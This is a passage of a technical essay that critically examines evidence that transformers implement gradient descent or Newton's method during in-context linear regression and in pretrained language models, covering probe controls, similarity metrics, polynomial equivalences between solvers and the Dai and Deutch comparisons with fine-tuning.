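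The probes also showed where in the prompt the information was. After n examples, they relied mainly on the vector at the position of the latest label, yₙ. Once there were more examples than unknown weights, they relied equally on the vectors at all the label positions after the fourth.

A flexible probe may compute its target itself from input information that any network would preserve. To control for this, Akyürek and colleagues trained a second network on prompts whose hidden weight vector was always (1, 1, 1, 1). This network can predict perfectly by summing the query's entries, without learning from the examples. They then gave it ordinary prompts with random weight vectors and trained probes on its activations. These probes recovered the moment vector significantly less well than probes on the original network, so the original network must have done some of the computation.

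This control is incomplete because a network that can ignore the labels need not combine them with the inputs, so its activations may lack the quantities a probe needs. A stricter control would combine inputs and labels for some purpose other than solving the regression. The problem matters most for the OLS weights. In four dimensions, S and Xᵀy together contain only 14 different numbers, and a probe with 512 hidden units might learn to compute an approximate OLS solution from them itself. The weights would then be readable from a layer that holds only S and Xᵀy.

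Neither vector distinguishes GD from the other candidates, since they all use Xᵀy and end at the OLS weights. The order in which the vectors appear is a little more informative. Fu and colleagues' construction for Newton's method doesn't use the labels until its last five layers, so Xᵀy should not appear early. An early Xᵀy fits GD or a direct solver better, though the probes were run on a smaller problem than Fu and colleagues studied, and a different network may well solve the problem differently. Only interventions can show whether the network uses the decoded vectors at all.

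### How the analyst's choices affect a match

In these experiments, the analyst fits a readout to each layer, picks the algorithm step that best matches it, uses a metric that ignores scale, and decides which algorithms to compare. A fair comparison between a network and an algorithm would leave the analyst nothing to adjust.

#### A readout fitted to each layer

A fitted readout returns the best linear prediction that a layer's contents allow, which need not be an estimate that the network itself has formed. The two-example problem from the beginning shows how large the difference can be. Two steps of GD with step size 0.5 predict 0.600 and then 0.940, when the right answer is 2. Suppose the second layer holds the new prediction but also keeps a copy of the old one. A linear readout can then compute

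20 × 0.940 − 28 × 0.600 = 2.

When S has eigenvalues 1 and 0.2, the same two coefficients give the exact OLS answer for every query and hidden weight vector, so a readout trained on such prompts would learn them. The second layer would then appear to have converged, even though the network had taken only two ordinary GD steps. If the eigenvalues vary across prompts, no fixed coefficients work perfectly, but a fitted readout can still gain some accuracy this way. Nonlinear probes with separate parameters for each prompt length could gain even more.

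#### A step count chosen to fit

Fu and colleagues' heatmaps compare each layer with 23 Newton iterations or 27 GD step counts. The number of the best-matching iterate is almost guaranteed to increase somewhat from layer to layer. If a network's predictions improve with depth and an algorithm's improve with each step, a later layer will tend to match a later iterate because their errors are of similar size. Only the shape of the increase is informative, and for Newton's method it is based on seven layers.

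The peaks are also flat. Newton iterations 16, 17, 18 and 19 all score 0.988 with layer 8, and GD scores 0.982 with the same layer anywhere from 400 to 1,000 steps. In layers this deep, differences in the fourth decimal place determine which step counts as the best match. The trend in the earlier layers is more reliable, because moving a few iterations away from the best match lowers the score by several hundredths.

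A trend can appear even without a close match. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels from small neural networks instead of linear functions. The transformer was much less similar to GD than before, but the matching number of GD steps still grew exponentially with depth.

#### A metric that ignores scale

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores lengths. In the two-example problem, GD's remaining errors along the two main directions are 0.0039 and 0.430 after eight steps, and practically zero and 0.0097 after 44 steps. The second error is about 44 times smaller after 44 steps, but the cosine between the two error vectors is 0.99996, because nearly all of the error lies in the slow direction both times. The error vector after seven iterations of Newton's method has the same cosine with GD's after eight steps. With 20 directions the effect is less extreme, but the problem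 remains.

High scores are also easy to get before any learning has happened. Compared with one Newton iteration, the first two layers score 0.920 on similarity of errors but about zero on similarity of induced weights. A readout that always outputs 0 would produce this pattern. Its errors are the labels with their signs reversed, and an algorithm that has barely started makes nearly the same errors. Fu and colleagues likewise describe layer 2 as not having learned anything yet.

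A readout that always answers 0 would have an expected cosine of about 0.49 against a perfect OLS solver. With t examples, where t is below 20, OLS misses the part of the weight vector that the examples don't cover, so its expected squared error is 20 − t. From 20 examples on, its error is zero. These errors add up to 190 over a prompt. The zero readout has an expected squared error of 20 at each of 40 positions, or 800 in total, which gives a cosine of about √(190/800) = 0.49. The heatmap gives 0.51 for layer 1 against Newton's method after 21 iterations, so a layer can score about 0.5 without doing any regression.

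The same calculation partly explains the high scores at the other end. A good solver makes nearly all of its errors on prompts with fewer than 20 examples, where those errors are unavoidable. Any two methods that come close to OLS will share them, so the cosine similarity between their errors will be close to 1.

Fu and colleagues defend cosine similarity by arguing that errors are usually small and that the direction of the induced weights is meaningful. They also report the same observations with Euclidean distance, which depends on scale. This answers much of the objection to their trend, but a score of 0.99 is still not impressive by itself.

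Another limitation of induced weights is that they describe only the part of a prediction that is linear in the query. Akyürek and colleagues found that their network's predictions were not fully linear when the prompt had fewer examples than unknown weights. Predictions from GD, Newton's method and OLS are exactly linear in the query, so the score does not measure this difference between them and the network.

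#### The list of candidates

The best match is only the best among the algorithms tested. When GD and Newton's method are compared, Newton's method gives the straight line. Conjugate gradient, which chooses each new direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress, also reaches a score of 0.994 at the last layer, after about 36 steps, though it converges more slowly than the network in the earlier layers. BFGS, which builds up its own approximation to the inverse of S, gives a straight line too. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

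Each algorithm's settings matter as much as its name. The gradient descent on their list uses a fixed step size, so ruling it out does not rule out every form of gradient descent.

### Tests with fewer free choices

The simplest safeguard is using one readout for all layers. If the same linear map recovers w₁·q after one layer and w₂·q after the next, the network must keep its running prediction in the same place and format, as a loop would. The GD construction of von Oswald and colleagues passes this test because the same sign reversal gives the prediction after every layer.

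The trained network of Fu and colleagues apparently doesn't store its estimate in the same format at every layer. They write that they need to retrain the readout at each layer for the predictions to improve progressively. The layers could still be computing the algorithm's iterates, because layers with separate weights can store the same quantity in different formats. But the network is then less like a loop than the straight-line match between layers and iterations suggests.

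The paper's own construction for Newton's method would do even worse on the readout test. It doesn't use the labels until near the end, and before then even a fitted readout could do no better than predict 0. A network can therefore run Newton's method exactly and still fail the test, which checks for wₖ·q but not for the state variable Mₖ. The trained network's predictions are readable from layer 3 on, so it must combine inputs and labels much earlier than the construction does.

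#### A step schedule fixed in advance

An analyst can also choose a rule for matching layers to iterations before looking at the scores. The published scores allow a partial check of this approach. Suppose layer 3 corresponds to iteration 2 and each later layer adds exactly three iterations. For layers 3 to 9, this rule gives scores within about 0.001 of those obtained by choosing the best iteration separately for each layer. This favours Fu and colleagues' interpretation, although the rule was derived from the same scores.

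The rule does not carry over to another network that Fu and colleagues trained, a 12-layer transformer with a single attention head per layer. Its sixth layer best matches iteration 6, where the rule gives 11, and its ninth layer best matches iteration 13, where the rule gives 20. Separately trained networks need not work at the same speed, but this means that "three iterations per layer" can't be used to predict the speed of a new network. A usable rule might also have to allow for setup layers. Hagiwara's construction has them, and its three layers approximate two steps of GD only when the prompt has many examples.

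In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained separate linear-attention networks with one to six layers on inputs of 10 numbers with 50 examples. They compared each network's final output with the result of running two algorithms for as many steps as the network had layers. The algorithms were iterative Newton, which squares the remaining error at every step, and a third-order version, which cubes it. This comparison used no fitted readouts, and the researchers did not choose which steps to match.

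For each comparison, they varied the first number of a test input and held the rest fixed. Within the range containing at least 99 per cent of training values, the networks' outputs lay between those of the two algorithms. Neither algorithm matched with the schedule fixed, but choosing the steps freely would probably have produced a reasonably good match with one or both.

Giannou and colleagues explain the result by counting powers of the data matrix. Starting from the matrix itself, linear attention can reach its third power after one layer and its ninth after two. After one and two iterations, Iterative Newton reaches the third and seventh powers, and the third-order version reaches the fifth and seventeenth. The networks' position between the two may therefore reflect how fast linear attention can raise the power, whatever algorithm the networks use.

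Their design also has a drawback. A six-layer network is not trained to produce a good answer after three layers, so its first half need not match a separately trained three-layer network. The comparison therefore tests how accuracy grows with depth, but it does not test the intermediate values inside any one network.

#### Scoring on new kinds of problems

The remaining safeguard is to fix the readouts and the schedule on one kind of problem and score them on another. In each of Fu and colleagues' experiments, the training and test prompts came from the same distribution. They showed that the straight line also appears for other distributions, but they did not show that readouts fitted on one distribution still work on another.

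The readout that turned 0.600 and 0.940 into 2 shows why this would help. If the second eigenvalue changes from 0.2 to 0.5 and the correct answer stays at 2, two steps of GD give predictions of 0.750 and 1.1875, and the readout returns 20 × 1.1875 − 28 × 0.750 = 2.75. An estimate that the network had formed by Newton's method would have stayed close to 2, so the apparent convergence was a product of the fit.

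Giannou and colleagues tested their networks on inputs beyond the usual range. There, the outputs of networks without layer normalization were no longer a linear function of the query. Both versions of Newton's method give linear functions everywhere, so in that range these networks compute a different kind of function from either version.

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) comes closer to combining the safeguards. It describes a single linear-attention layer that processes its own output repeatedly before estimating the regression weights. The architecture makes every pass use the same network weights, and the number of passes is fixed in training. Training with more passes moved the network towards a general-purpose GD solver and improved its results on unfamiliar problems, even when its error on familiar ones was already zero. Networks with zero error on their training distribution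 can therefore differ in how close they are to GD, and scores on familiar prompts would not reveal the difference.

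## Several algorithms can fit the same layerwise data

Fu and colleagues match successive layers to a steadily growing number of Newton iterations and to an exponentially growing number of gradient descent steps. On regression problems, one match largely follows from the other because the two algorithms pass through closely related estimates, so the second match adds little evidence to the first.

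### Newton's estimates are also gradient descent's estimates

Suppose iterative Newton starts from M₀ = aI, a multiple of the identity matrix. The error I − MₖS then starts at I − aS. Each iteration squares it, so after k iterations

I − MₖS = (I − aS)ᴺ, where N = 2ᵏ.

Each GD step with step size a multiplies the gap between the estimate and the OLS solution w by I − aS, so after N steps from zero the gap is (I − aS)ᴺw. Newton's estimate after k iterations is MₖXᵀy, which equals MₖSw because w satisfies Sw = Xᵀy. Its gap is (I − aS)ᴺw with N = 2ᵏ, so Newton's estimate after k iterations is exactly GD's estimate after 2ᵏ steps.

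In the two-example problem, where S has eigenvalues 1 and 0.2, starting from M₀ = 0.5I gives these values:

| Newton iterations | Mₖ along the two directions | Prediction | GD steps with the same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.600 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.940 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.938 and 1.720 | 1.281 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.996 and 2.848 | 1.566 | 8 |

The entries of Mₖ approach 1 and 5, as in the inverse of S, and the predictions match those in the GD table at the beginning. If a network's layers produced these four predictions, the number of matching steps would grow linearly with depth for Newton's method and exponentially for GD. Both matches would be perfect, so the predictions would not be evidence for one algorithm over the other.

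Newton's method reaches the same estimate as gradient descent in fewer steps by repeated squaring. Repeated squaring also computes 3⁸ in three multiplications (9, 81, 6,561) instead of seven. Newton's method skips the estimates that gradient descent produces at steps three, five, six and seven.

### The effect of the starting matrix

Fu and colleagues start from M₀ = αS instead. The error then begins at I − αS², and after k iterations it is (I − αS²)ᴺ, again with N = 2ᵏ. This is the error that GD leaves after 2ᵏ steps if S multiplies every gradient:

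wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + αS(Xᵀy − Swₖ).

So the method matches preconditioned GD, with S itself as the preconditioner. Expanding the second iteration makes the pattern visible:

M₂ = 4αS − 6α²S³ + 4α³S⁵ − α⁴S⁷.

The coefficients 4, 6, 4 and 1 come from expanding a fourth power. (Fu and colleagues print 4, 12, 16 and 16, which do not follow from their update rule.)

S is a poor preconditioner because it enlarges the steps in directions where GD is already fast. In the two-example problem, Newton's method takes seven iterations from M₀ = S and six from M₀ = 0.5I to bring the slow direction's error below 1 per cent. If the smallest eigenvalue is 0.02, it takes 14 iterations from S and nine from 0.5I.

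The starting matrix also determines how many plain GD steps match a given number of Newton iterations. After j steps of size η, GD has nearly converged in directions with eigenvalues well above 1/(ηj) and has made little progress in those with eigenvalues well below it. For Newton's method started from αS, the corresponding boundary after k iterations is 1/√(α2ᵏ). When the eigenvalues cover a wide range, the best match should occur where the two boundaries are equal, so the matching number of GD steps grows by a factor of about √2 per Newton iteration.

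The published scores roughly agree with this estimate, though they include only every 50th GD step. Between layers 6 and 7, the best-matching Newton iteration rises from 10 to 14. Those four additional iterations should multiply the matching number of GD steps by four, and the best-matching listed step rises from 50 to about 200. The exponential curve for GD therefore gives little information beyond the straight line for Newton's method.

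The rate of three iterations per layer also depends on the starting matrix. If the algorithm starts from aI, the boundary is at 1/(a2ᵏ) after k iterations, so moving it the same distance takes about half as many iterations. Each layer would then correspond to roughly one and a half iterations.

### Polynomials in S

Gradient descent, Newton's method and several other solvers compute an estimate of the form p(S)Xᵀy, where p is a polynomial. The share of the error remaining along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ is r(λ) = 1 − λp(λ).

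| Method | Share of the error left at eigenvalue λ |
|---|---|
| GD, k steps of size η | (1 − ηλ)ᵏ |
| GD with S as preconditioner, k steps | (1 − αλ²)ᵏ |
| Newton from aI, k iterations | (1 − aλ)ᴺ, N = 2ᵏ |
| Newton from αS, k iterations | (1 − αλ²)ᴺ, N = 2ᵏ |
| GD with a different size for each step | (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ)…(1 − ηₖλ) |
| Conjugate gradient, k steps | a polynomial of degree k, new for each prompt |

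Chebyshev methods belong in the row with varying step sizes. They take a known range of eigenvalues and use the polynomial that minimizes the largest remaining share over that range. Conjugate gradient doesn't need this range because it computes its polynomial from the prompt's inputs and labels. With a fixed preconditioner Γ, like the one a single linear attention layer learns, the estimate is a polynomial in ΓS applied to ΓXᵀy, and the same reasoning applies after a change of coordinates.

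If S has eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, the prediction for a query q is

Σᵢ (1 − r(λᵢ)) (q·vᵢ)(w·vᵢ).

The polynomial affects the prediction only through its values at the eigenvalues of that prompt. Two methods whose polynomials agree at those points make the same prediction for every query, even if the polynomials differ everywhere else.

For example, GD with step sizes 1 and then 5 solves the two-example problem exactly. The first step removes the error at eigenvalue 1 and the second removes it at 0.2, so the prediction is 1.2 after the first step and 2 after the second. Conjugate gradient also reaches 2 in two steps, because it needs at most one step per distinct eigenvalue. Both methods then give the same prediction as a closed-form solver.

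The vector p(S)Xᵀy is a weighted sum of the example inputs for every polynomial p. Fu and colleagues also tested whether their network's induced weight vector is such a sum, and it nearly was, even with fewer examples than dimensions. They took this as additional validation of their proposed mechanism, but it supports every algorithm with this polynomial form equally.

### Why the spread of eigenvalues matters

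If all the eigenvalues of a prompt are close to some number c, each method in the table leaves a share r(c) of the initial error that is nearly the same in every direction. Its estimate is then approximately (1 − r(c))w, where w is the OLS solution. The methods differ only in how much they shorten w, and an analyst can usually remove that difference by choosing the step count. The difference doesn't affect cosine similarity between the weight vectors.

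The shape of the polynomial matters when the eigenvalues are widely spread. The next table compares 13 steps of GD (step size 0.5) with seven Newton iterations (starting from M₀ = 0.5S). The two leave almost the same error at eigenvalue 0.1.

| Eigenvalue | Error left by GD | Error left by Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 0.852 |
| 0.09 | 0.550 | 0.595 |
| 0.10 | 0.513 | 0.526 |
| 0.11 | 0.479 | 0.460 |
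| 0.20 | 0.254 | 0.075 |

GD and Newton would be hard to tell apart on prompts with eigenvalues between 0.09 and 0.11. At 0.2, GD leaves more than three times as much error as Newton. Changing the number of GD steps would not make the two match at every eigenvalue, because doubling a small eigenvalue roughly squares the share of the error that GD leaves, while it raises Newton's share from this starting point to roughly the fourth power.

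However, 2ᵏ steps of GD and k steps of Newton's method started at aI give identical polynomials, so a researcher cannot distinguish them by varying the spread of eigenvalues. The two methods differ only in how they reach the estimate.

### Conjugate gradient and BFGS on the same layers

In the comparisons by Fu and colleagues, conjugate gradient's best similarity-of-errors scores are at least as high as those of Newton's method in every layer from the third on:

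| Layer | Newton iteration | Score | Conjugate gradient step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 | 0.937 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.923 | 2 | 0.923 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.927 | about 4 | 0.930 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.954 | about 7 | 0.957 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.980 | 12 to 18 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 16 to 19 | 0.988 | 24 to 34 | 0.990 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.993 | 37 or more | 0.994 |

The differences are tiny, and I would not take them as evidence for conjugate gradient. But they mean the similarity scores alone give no reason to prefer Newton's method. The argument again depends on the step counts, which roughly double from layer to layer for conjugate gradient.

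Those step counts probably reflect rounding errors as well as the algorithm itself. With 20 unknowns, conjugate gradient finishes in at most 20 steps in exact arithmetic, but its match with the last layers kept improving until about step 36. Rounding errors slow the method down on badly conditioned prompts.

A transformer can also double the highest power of S at each layer. By Giannou and colleagues' count, one layer of linear attention can triple it, whereas each step of conjugate gradient raises it by one. For a given degree, conjugate gradient finds the polynomial with the smallest squared error on the examples. If a network had learned nearly optimal polynomials whose degree doubled at each layer, its successive layers would therefore match conjugate gradient after about 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. Its layerwise predictions could look like those of conjugate gradient or Newton's method, although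 it would not be running the steps of either.

BFGS fit the network well, so Fu and colleagues claimed only that the network implements some second-order method. The number of BFGS steps that best matches each layer increases linearly from layer 6 to layer 11, and from layer 4 to layer 11 on their badly conditioned prompts. A version of BFGS that remembers only the last few steps made slower progress than the network.

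The name BFGS does not fully specify an algorithm. By a textbook result, if BFGS starts from the identity matrix and always moves to the lowest point along its current direction, it visits the same estimates as conjugate gradient on a least-squares problem. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the two produced different trends. The difference must come from details such as the starting matrix, the rule for step lengths or rounding. A comparison that is sensitive to such details is only weak evidence about which named algorithm a network implements.

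### GD++ and second-order gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues started from gradient descent and arrived at something similar with GD++, the variant they fitted to networks with several linear attention layers. Besides updating the labels, each layer of GD++ changes all the inputs, including the query:

xⱼ ← (I − γS)xⱼ.

The number γ controls the strength of the change. The fit to a two-layer network that used the same weights twice had one tuned γ. The fit to a five-layer network with separate weights had a γ and a step size tuned for each layer, 10 numbers in all, and the match was again almost perfect. Ten is small compared with the number of weights in the network, but many more than plain GD requires.

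Changing the inputs changes the problem the next layer solves. An eigenvalue λ of S becomes λ(1 − γλ)². In the two-example problem, γ = 0.5 turns the eigenvalues 1 and 0.2 into 0.25 and 0.162, which lowers the condition number from 5 to about 1.5. The next GD step can then make similar progress in both directions.

The trained networks appear to use γ in this way. Von Oswald and colleagues extracted γ values of 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029 from networks trained with 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples per prompt. With more examples, the eigenvalues grow and γ falls. With 25 examples, the eigenvalues ranged from 0.097 to 7.712 across 10,000 prompts, a ratio of about 80. By the formula, γ = 0.099 reduces this ratio to at most about 16.

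GD++ resembles Newton's method in how the powers of S grow and how fast the eigenvalues become equal. The matrix for the changed inputs is S(I − γS)², which contains the third power of S, and after another layer it contains the ninth. The function λ(1 − γλ)² is flat at its peak, where λ = 1/(3γ), so an eigenvalue 10 per cent away from the peak ends up only about 0.75 per cent away from the others. With γ adjusted, the next layer reduces the difference to about 0.004 per cent. Each layer roughly squares the deviation, as each step of Newton's method does.

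Vladymyrov and colleagues found in 2024 that GD++, a variant of gradient descent, can imitate iterative Newton by implicitly approximating the inverse, and that it reaches second-order convergence rates. Fu and colleagues cite this result in a footnote as support for their own claim. But von Oswald and colleagues present GD++ as an accelerated version of gradient descent and describe deep transformers as implementing it. The same network could therefore count as evidence for both accounts, depending on whether GD++ is classed as gradient descent or as a second-order method.

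Speed alone doesn't determine whether an algorithm counts as gradient descent, because the answer also depends on what one step may contain. Fu and colleagues cite lower bounds showing that gradient-based methods cannot substantially improve on GD's dependence on the desired accuracy, but those bounds are on the number of gradient evaluations. GD++ is not limited by them because it multiplies every input by a matrix that depends on S, which supplies more information about the curvature than one gradient does.

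### When two iterative algorithms count as the same

A newly published optimization method may be an old one in different notation, so researchers have a practical reason to check whether two algorithms are equivalent. *An automatic system to detect equivalence between iterative algorithms* (Zhao, Lessard and Udell, 2021) compares algorithms by their queries to an oracle, a black box that returns information about the problem, such as the gradient at a chosen point. Two algorithms are oracle-equivalent on a set of problems if, from suitable starting points, they make the same queries in the same order for every problem in the set and every oracle.

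The definition ignores how an algorithm stores its variables. For example, Zhao and colleagues describe four methods that appeared separately in work on saddle-point problems, online optimization, generative adversarial networks and variational inequalities. Without the constraints in some of the original versions, all four produce identical sequences.

An algorithm's transfer function is a formula for how its queries depend on the oracle's earlier answers. If two algorithms make the same oracle calls in each iteration, they are oracle-equivalent exactly when their transfer functions are identical, so equivalence can be checked without running them. This test applies to algorithms that combine their stored values and the oracle's answers linearly and repeat the same update at every iteration.

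A looser relation, shift equivalence, allows the two sequences of queries to differ by a few calls at the start. *Algebraic characterization of equivalence between oracle-based iterative algorithms* (2025) gives an efficient check for it. The check requires that corresponding entries of the two transfer functions differ at most by time delays, and that a single set of shifts accounts for all the delays.

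Under this framework, the GD construction from the weight comparisons is the same algorithm as textbook GD, because both evaluate the gradient at the same points w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on. They are the same algorithm even though they store different numbers of variables, since textbook GD stores a weight vector and the constructed network stores one residual per example.

GD and Newton's method count as different algorithms because GD evaluates a gradient at every step, while iterative Newton multiplies matrices and evaluates none. Zhao and colleagues call it meaningless to compare algorithms with different oracle calls. Newton's update is also quadratic in Mₖ, so it falls outside their linear framework.

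GD and Newton's method coincide at certain steps because the problem is linear regression. If we replace the squared error with another smooth error function, GD can still run, but its gap no longer shrinks by the fixed factor I − aS, and the identity with Newton's method no longer holds. Data from regression prompts alone therefore cannot show that the two algorithms meet the requirement that their queries agree for every possible oracle.

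The definition is harder to apply to a trained network. A transformer has no separate component that answers gradient queries, so a researcher first has to decide which activations represent a query and which represent the answer. Zhao and colleagues' method also does not recognize two algorithms as equivalent when their stored variables are related nonlinearly. In their example, one algorithm stores the exponential of the other's variable but performs the same search. A network could encode its estimate nonlinearly too.

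Equivalent algorithms can still differ in memory use and numerical stability, so calling two algorithms "the same" means choosing which differences to ignore. For the claims about transformers, I think the most useful standard is that two networks run the same algorithm if they carry the same information from step to step and update it by the same rule, however they encode it. This is stricter than requiring the same estimates and looser than requiring the same stored numbers.

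### Measurements that separate the candidates

#### The error at each eigenvalue

A researcher can choose example inputs so that S has known, widely spread eigenvalues, then measure the fraction of the error that remains along each eigenvector after each layer. This gives a curve r(λ) for each layer instead of a single similarity score. For a fixed number of steps and small λ, the logarithm of the curve falls roughly in proportion to λ for GD and to λ² for Newton's method started from αS. A Chebyshev polynomial of sufficient degree crosses zero several times within its range, so its estimates overshoot at some eigenvalues and fall short at others.

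Conjugate gradient is more distinctive. If the hidden weight vector lies along a single eigenvector, it finds the answer in one step, whatever the eigenvalue. For GD with preset step sizes, Newton's method and GD++, the prediction for the sum of two label lists equals the sum of the predictions for each list, given the same inputs and query. Conjugate gradient violates this additivity before it converges, because its polynomial depends on the labels. Researchers can test for additivity at any layer with a linear readout, without choosing which algorithm step matches the layer.

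Such prompts have to stay close to the ones the network was trained on, because otherwise a mismatch might show only that the network's method breaks down on unfamiliar inputs.

#### The convergence rate per layer

If each layer performed the same fixed number of GD steps with the same step size, the error in each direction would shrink by a constant factor per layer. The percentage decrease in total error could shrink in later layers, as the remaining error came to lie in the directions that converge slowly, but it could never grow. Fu and colleagues found that it grew between layers 3 and 8 on prompts with more examples than dimensions, and also in a 24-layer network. Improvement slowed in the last layers, where they suggest that the error was already too small for further precision to help.

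This is good evidence against a plain GD loop, with or without a fixed preconditioner. It is weaker evidence against GD whose step sizes vary between layers, because a well-chosen later step can remove much more error than an earlier one. It does not distinguish Newton's method from GD++, since both can speed up in this way.

#### The information that the layers carry

The candidates differ most clearly in their state variables:

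| Method | What it carries forward | Effect of changing only the labels |
|---|---|---|
| GD | the estimate or the residuals | changes linearly |
| Iterative Newton | Mₖ, or the products Mₖxⱼ | no change |
| GD++ | transformed inputs and residuals | only the residuals change |
| Conjugate gradient | the estimate, the gradient and a search direction | changes nonlinearly |

The last column suggests a simple experiment in which a researcher keeps a prompt's inputs fixed, varies the labels, and records which parts of each layer's activations change. In a network that runs Newton's method, the part that represents Mₖ should not change with the labels, but it should still improve from layer to layer. A GD network should have no such part.

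The early predictions of Fu and colleagues' network would fit GD++, which transforms inputs and updates residuals at the same time. But they do not rule out Newton's method, because a network could carry Mₖ and also compute an estimate at each layer that later layers don't use. Telling the two apart requires changing the estimate or the transformed inputs while the network runs and checking which change affects later layers.

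## Similarity scores in pretrained language models

Unlike the regression networks, a large language model is trained to predict the next word of ordinary text, and it develops the ability to learn tasks from examples during that training. Nobody can write down the iterates for a task such as judging film reviews, so researchers have compared the model with a copy that they fine-tuned, or trained further, on the same examples.

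### Attention rewritten as a weight update

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that a language model given examples is in effect fine-tuning itself. They started from an old identity about linear layers. Gradient descent changes a layer's weight matrix W₀ by adding a product eᵢxᵢᵀ for each training example, where xᵢ is the input and eᵢ is the error signal for the output, scaled by the step size. For a new input q, the trained layer computes

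(W₀ + Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ)q = W₀q + Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢ·q).

The last sum has the form of linear attention, with xᵢ·q as the relevance score and eᵢ as the information passed on. Dai and colleagues read the identity in the other direction. Without softmax, an attention head adds up terms vᵢ(kᵢ·q), where the head computes the vectors kᵢ and vᵢ from token i. If W_query collects the terms from the query's own text, the head's output is

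(W_query + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q,

where the sum now runs over the tokens of the examples. Dai and colleagues treat W_query as the initial weights, the sum as an update to them, and the vectors vᵢ as "meta-gradients".

The algebra is correct for linear attention, but it puts no condition on vᵢ. In gradient descent, eᵢ depends on how far the model's answer to example i is from the label, whereas in an attention head, vᵢ can be any vector the head's weights produce from token i. A head that copies a name from earlier in a story also fits the formula. Von Oswald and colleagues, by contrast, choose weights that make these vectors the residuals of a regression. The formula's "initial weights" are not fixed either, since W_query changes with the text of the query.

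### Four comparisons with fine-tuning

The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore depends on experiments. Dai and colleagues used two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification datasets. They compared putting up to 32 labelled examples in the prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same examples. The fine-tuning made one pass through the examples in the same order and changed only the matrices that produce the attention's k and v vectors. The paper lists the same examples, the same order and the effect on attention as similarities between the two procedures, but the experiment's design guaranteed all three.

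One measure of similarity is the share of test items corrected by fine-tuning that in-context learning also corrected. It averaged 86 per cent for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. These figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they look, because in-context learning can score highly just by correcting most errors. On SST2, a dataset of film reviews, the smaller model got 70.5 per cent right without examples, 73.9 per cent after fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent with examples in the prompt. In-context learning must therefore have corrected at least 75 per cent of the items the model originally got wrong, regardless of which ones fine-tuning corrected. The score on this dataset was 92 per cent. The measure also ignores the many items that only in-context learning corrected.

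For another measure, SimAOU, Dai and colleagues recorded each layer's attention output for the last token with no examples, with examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning. SimAOU is the cosine similarity between the change caused by the prompt examples and the change caused by fine-tuning. It averaged 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger, compared with about zero for random changes. At a cosine of 0.2, only 4 per cent of one change's squared length lies along the direction of the other.

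SimAM compares attention maps, the relevance scores (before softmax) that the last token gives to the tokens of the query. In the smaller model, the scores with examples in the prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.338 with the scores before fine-tuning and 0.442 with the scores after it. Most of the similarity therefore existed before fine-tuning.

Finally, Dai and colleagues ranked the example tokens by how much attention each procedure gives them. The rank correlation was about 0.2, again compared with zero for random weights. A fine-tuned model receives no examples in the prompt, so they had to define its attention to the examples indirectly, by comparing the internal vectors of the training tokens with that of the last token. Both rankings therefore reflect some kind of similarity to the last token, and might agree a little in any network.

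They also built a transformer whose attention includes a running average of past values, by analogy with momentum, a standard way to speed up gradient descent. Adding the running average raised average accuracy on six in-context learning datasets from 51.9 to 54.7 per cent. The result is useful for model design, but the change also strengthens attention to recent tokens, which is enough to explain an improvement without gradient descent.

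### How unrelated changes can score 1/4

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found a flaw in how SimAOU was calculated. Dai and colleagues scaled every attention output to length 1 before subtracting one from another, which can make two unrelated changes look similar.

Let z, a vector of length 1, be the output without examples. Suppose that in-context learning adds a random vector r and fine-tuning adds another random vector r′, each of length √3. In a space with many dimensions, z, r and r′ are all nearly perpendicular to each other. The cosine between r and r′ is therefore close to zero, as it should be for unrelated changes.

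Now scale the outputs first. By Pythagoras, z + r and z + r′ both have length √(1 + 3) = 2, so the measured changes become

(z + r)/2 − z = (r − z)/2 and (z + r′)/2 − z = (r′ − z)/2.

Both now contain −z. The dot product of r − z and r′ − z is z·z = 1, and each has length 2, so their cosine is 1/(2 × 2) = 1/4.

More generally, if the unrelated changes make the output s times as long, the score is (1 − 1/s)/2, which approaches 1/2 as s grows. An s of about 1.6 would be enough to produce the score that Dai and colleagues reported for the smaller model. Their random baseline wouldn't reveal the problem if they drew the random changes directly, because those changes don't contain −z.

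When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they got 0.187 with the scaling and 0.102 without it. They also corrected SimAM to compare the changes in attention scores rather than the scores themselves, and the average fell from 0.435 to 0.267.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

A random vector is an easy baseline to beat. Two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so almost any shared influence will produce a higher score. Deutch and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, a network of the same architecture with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so it can't contain a learned optimizer. Akyürek and colleagues' control for probes served a similar purpose.

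The table gives the corrected scores, with averages calculated from the rounded values.

| Dataset | Attention output, trained | Attention output, untrained | Attention map, trained | Attention map, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
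| Average | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.220 | 0.150 |

The untrained network scored as high as the trained one on attention outputs. A network that kept its trained embeddings and layer normalizations but had random weights elsewhere scored even higher, 0.124 on average. The similarity of attention outputs is therefore not evidence that training produced an optimizer. It may come from running the same texts through the same architecture.

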